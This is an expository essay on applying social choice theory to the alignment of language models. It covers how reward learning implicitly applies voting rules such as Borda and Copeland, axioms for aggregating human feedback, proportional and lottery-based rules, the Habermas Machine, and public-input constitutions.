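Bylaws can end the regress for a club, but the millions of people who use the same language model have never agreed to any. People disagree about how the model should respond by default when someone asks for its view on abortion or a joke about a religion. Whoever trains the model has to turn these conflicting views into one behavior, so some rule decides it, whether or not anyone chose that rule on purpose. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose this rule deliberately. They expect this to give a fairer system, more accurate answers on questions of fact and wider acceptance.

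### Where the votes come in

People's judgments most often enter training through annotators, whose comparisons of responses train a reward model. In *constitutional AI*, the developer writes a list of principles and a language model judges responses by them, so people can vote on the principles instead. A model can also draft statements on behalf of a group, whose members then vote on the drafts.

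Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons implicitly applies a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, the model ranks responses by average win rate, as Borda does. The model predicts how often one response beats another from the gap between their scores, and at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by average win rate. Many developers first replace the annotators' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice, and the same training then ranks responses as Copeland does. This step looks like data cleaning but changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, and neither the annotators nor the users chose either rule.

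Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues object in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that Borda can override a majority. Their example is the same five-person profile, with colors as the options, on which 86 percent of Ambuehl and Bernheim's Zurich students chose the Borda winner over the majority's first choice. The example is therefore poor evidence that people would find the result unfair.

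Conitzer and colleagues suggest making the vote explicit. Several people would rank the same responses, a chosen voting rule would combine their rankings, and the reward model would learn from the result.

### Unanimity and majorities in reward models

Standard training treats disagreement among annotators as error around a correct score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that this makes little sense when people hold different values, and that axioms are then a better test. They propose two:

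- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majorities on all pairs fit into one ranking, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, the scores follow it.

The paper studies linear rewards, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. The standard training method and a broad class of similar ones can violate both axioms. Their failure to respect unanimous preferences is surprising, because Borda always respects them.

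Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show the cause with a single annotator and a cap on the total size of the feature weights. Suppose response A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator cares twice as much about the second feature as the first, so they rank the responses A, C, B. Training puts nearly all the weight on the first feature because that separates A widely from the other two. C then scores about −0.01, below B's 0, even though the only annotator preferred C to B. With several annotators, no explicit cap is needed because their disagreements penalize large scores in either direction.

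Ge and colleagues' remedy fills the ranking from the top. At each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the best Copeland record. Copeland alone would not be enough, because any linear rule that uses only the winner of each one-to-one contest can violate unanimity. The remedy assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each annotator's ranking.

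In later work, Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training and look for other ways to satisfy the axioms. They find that more flexible reward models don't solve the problem, since polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate unanimity. But if the comparisons are chosen to be equally long and to cover all directions in feature space evenly, linear rewards respect unanimity under suitable assumptions, though they can still violate majority consistency.

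Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, address the fact that linear rewards can't produce every ranking. If three responses are described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, the middle one can never come first, even if everybody likes it best. They add a separate correction to each response's score and calculate the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. These corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so only the linear part can score new ones. Their second method therefore also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, which leaves fewer violations but makes the corrections larger. On a dataset of real people's preferences, the linear part had 16 percent fewer violations than standard training.

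How much this matters depends on who the voters are. Hollender and Kraiczy note that a large group of people will seldom agree unanimously. They apply the axiom instead to a few principles, treating each as a voter, an approach Conitzer and colleagues also suggest. A violation then means that a response can score higher than one that is more helpful and less toxic, which is hard to defend.

### The majority's answer or a share for each group

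Maura-Rivero and colleagues want a model to give the Condorcet winner when there is one and to vary its answers when majorities form a cycle. Maximal lotteries do both, and the researchers prove that a family of training methods called *Nash learning from human feedback* approximates these lotteries. These methods skip the scores and train the model to give responses that people prefer to those of any rival version at least half the time.

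Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that both methods ignore large minorities. If 51 percent of people prefer one response and 49 percent another, a fully optimized model always gives the first. Developers reduce this effect by penalizing the model for departing from the starting model, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that the result then depends partly on that unaligned starting model.

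Kim and colleagues group people by their favorite response and propose two axioms. *Population-proportional alignment* requires a rule to choose each group's favorite with a probability of at least some fraction of the group's share of the population. *Population-bounded manipulability* limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that only a group including everyone could make its favorite certain. Random Dictatorship satisfies both perfectly, but it needs to know people's first choices, which pairwise comparisons don't always reveal. For example, two people with the rankings ABC and CBA split on every pair, and so do two people with the rankings BAC and CAB, but someone ranks B first only in the second case. Kim and colleagues' method works out which group sizes would fit the comparisons and sets the probabilities accordingly. All four rules in the table respect unanimous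 preferences.

| Rule | Always gives the Condorcet winner | Monotonic | Gives each group a share | Needs only comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (ideal reward learning) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Maximal lotteries (Nash learning) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Random Dictatorship | no | yes | yes | no |
| Kim and colleagues' method | no | yes | yes | yes |

No rule can have a yes in both the first and third columns, because guaranteeing a minority a share means the Condorcet winner sometimes loses. Kim and colleagues' method has a setting that moves it towards one property or the other.

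### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps groups find common ground, uses a named voting rule. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Up to five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts a set of group statements, for example 32.
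3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks the best drafts.
5. The people rank these themselves and criticize the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

The developers trained it on data from 2,110 people in Britain. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred its statements, which outperformed those of human mediators. When the developers removed parts of the system in turn, the simulated election mattered most for how much people endorsed the statements. They tested the predictions and the counting together, so the result doesn't show that Schulze does better than another rule would.

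An earlier version added up predicted scores or looked only at the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings because using scores requires comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's, and because people could gain by exaggerating. Immunity to clones is arguably an equally good reason to use Schulze, because the drafting model avoided only exact repeats, and Delemazure found perfect clones in more than a third of similar five-person votes on model-written statements.

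The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. The Schulze method guarantees neither outcome, so the balance probably comes from the drafting, which can combine views that a fixed list of options would keep separate. The predictions are a weak point, since language models may be less accurate for people who don't write standard English. If votes are badly predicted, the result is unfair even when they are counted accurately, so Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

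### Constitutions with public input

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. They used Polis, an online platform that sorts participants into opinion groups based on their votes. The organizers favored principles with a high *group-aware consensus*, which is the product of the rates of agreement in each group.

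Approval voting and group-aware consensus can rank the same principles differently. Suppose there are groups of 800 and 200 people. One principle is supported by 90 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller, or 76 percent overall. Another is supported by 65 percent of each group. Approval voting ranks the first principle higher, while group-aware consensus ranks the second higher, by 0.42 to 0.18. Group-aware consensus gives a small group much more influence than its size would, which protects minorities but also makes the result depend on how the software draws the groups.

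OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design procedures for public input. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, found that the teams shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

### How training differs from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists several ways learning from feedback differs from voting, and each affects which criteria deserve weight.

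An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a model can generate endless responses. Independence of clones therefore matters more, and Conitzer and colleagues note that Borda violates it badly. Dai and Fleisig think that axioms about a single winner, such as electing whatever a majority ranks first, have no clear counterpart for AI systems. Condorcet-consistency is also weaker here than it sounds, because it can apply only to the sampled responses.

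Few people give feedback, and each sees little. If the public splits 52 to 48, the smaller side will lead in about three in ten random samples of 100 people. A rule that gives the winning side everything would then make the system give the wrong answer every time, so stability under small changes should count for more. A single comparison per person also doesn't show how strongly people feel. A population that doesn't care and one split between strong opposing views can produce the same results, but Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish them under mild conditions. The participation axiom, by contrast, matters less when the developer decides whom to ask.

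Researchers disagree about how much strategic voting matters. Dai and Fleisig consider it less pressing when there are many options and the vote produces a scoring rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. The rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. The risk is probably small with paid annotators who have no stake in the answers and larger on an open platform, where organized groups and fake accounts can take part.

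**A reward model must score responses and serve people that were not in its training data.** Dai and Fleisig reword the axioms to cover these cases, but the rewording can change what an axiom means. Their version of Condorcet-consistency compares average strength of preference. If two people prefer X by 1 point and a third prefers Y by 5, Y beats X even though the majority prefers X. Even if the reward model scores responses well, the model trained on those scores may still behave badly.

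Lotteries suit language models, which already choose their words partly at random. Conitzer and colleagues think it may be unfair to always give the same answer to a controversial question. A group that votes once by lottery can get a bad draw, but this objection is weaker when millions of people ask a model. Answering in proportion to people's preferences is still a poor fit for dangerous requests. If 5 percent of annotators preferred a response that explains how to make a poison, a proportional model would sometimes give it. A model can also include several views in one answer. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work on choosing sets of statements that represent a population's opinions proportionally.

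**The developer can revise the result.** Correcting a model is easier than undoing the election of a bad president, so rare failures matter less if someone notices them. Monotonicity matters more, because developers often revise a model by adding feedback, and a new comparison that favors a response shouldn't lower its score. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) finds that many preference-learning methods satisfy a local version of this axiom. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) propose using axioms to audit trained systems, and warn that requirements enforced only through penalties can fail without anyone noticing. Developers who revise often could also give more weight to groups that lost earlier decisions, as in perpetual voting.

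### Objections to a single rule

Preferences may be the wrong input for a voting rule. Dai and Fleisig cite evidence that annotators favor flattering or long responses, and even a perfect voting rule would pass those biases on. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should correct for such effects, but worry that developers could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Abramowitz and Mattei add that people care about how a decision is made, which a ranking of outcomes can't express. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's related criticism of the Habermas Machine, that aiming for consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons that deliberation is meant to allow.

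Some matters may also need protection from any vote. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to learning from feedback. Suppose an assistant could discuss explicit fiction with Ann only, with Bob only, or with neither.

- Ann prefers neither, then Ann, then Bob. She may decide about her own account, so "neither" must beat "Ann".
- Bob prefers Ann, then Bob, then neither. He may decide about his, so "Bob" must beat "neither".
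- Both prefer "Ann" to "Bob", so by unanimity "Ann" must beat "Bob".

These requirements form a cycle, so no choice satisfies all three. Sen proved that a rule that works for every profile and respects unanimity can guarantee such rights to at most one person. A developer who wants to protect everyone's rights therefore has to settle those rights before counting preferences, or ignore preferences about other people's private choices.

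The most practical objection is that one model need not serve everybody. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to that of a group choosing a restaurant, who can split up if they disagree. Developers could train separate models for different communities or adapt one model to each user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Conitzer and colleagues add that systems with different goals may conflict, and that a government may need one system for all its citizens.

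Splitting up also doesn't help when a system affects people who never chose it, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) presents a model of preferences in which many well-known rules select the same option, so a designer could cite the good properties of all of them to justify a decision. But the model draws the value of each option independently at random, so it treats people's disagreements as random variation around a shared scale. If the public divides into camps with opposing values, the rules can select different options, and the designer still has to choose a rule.
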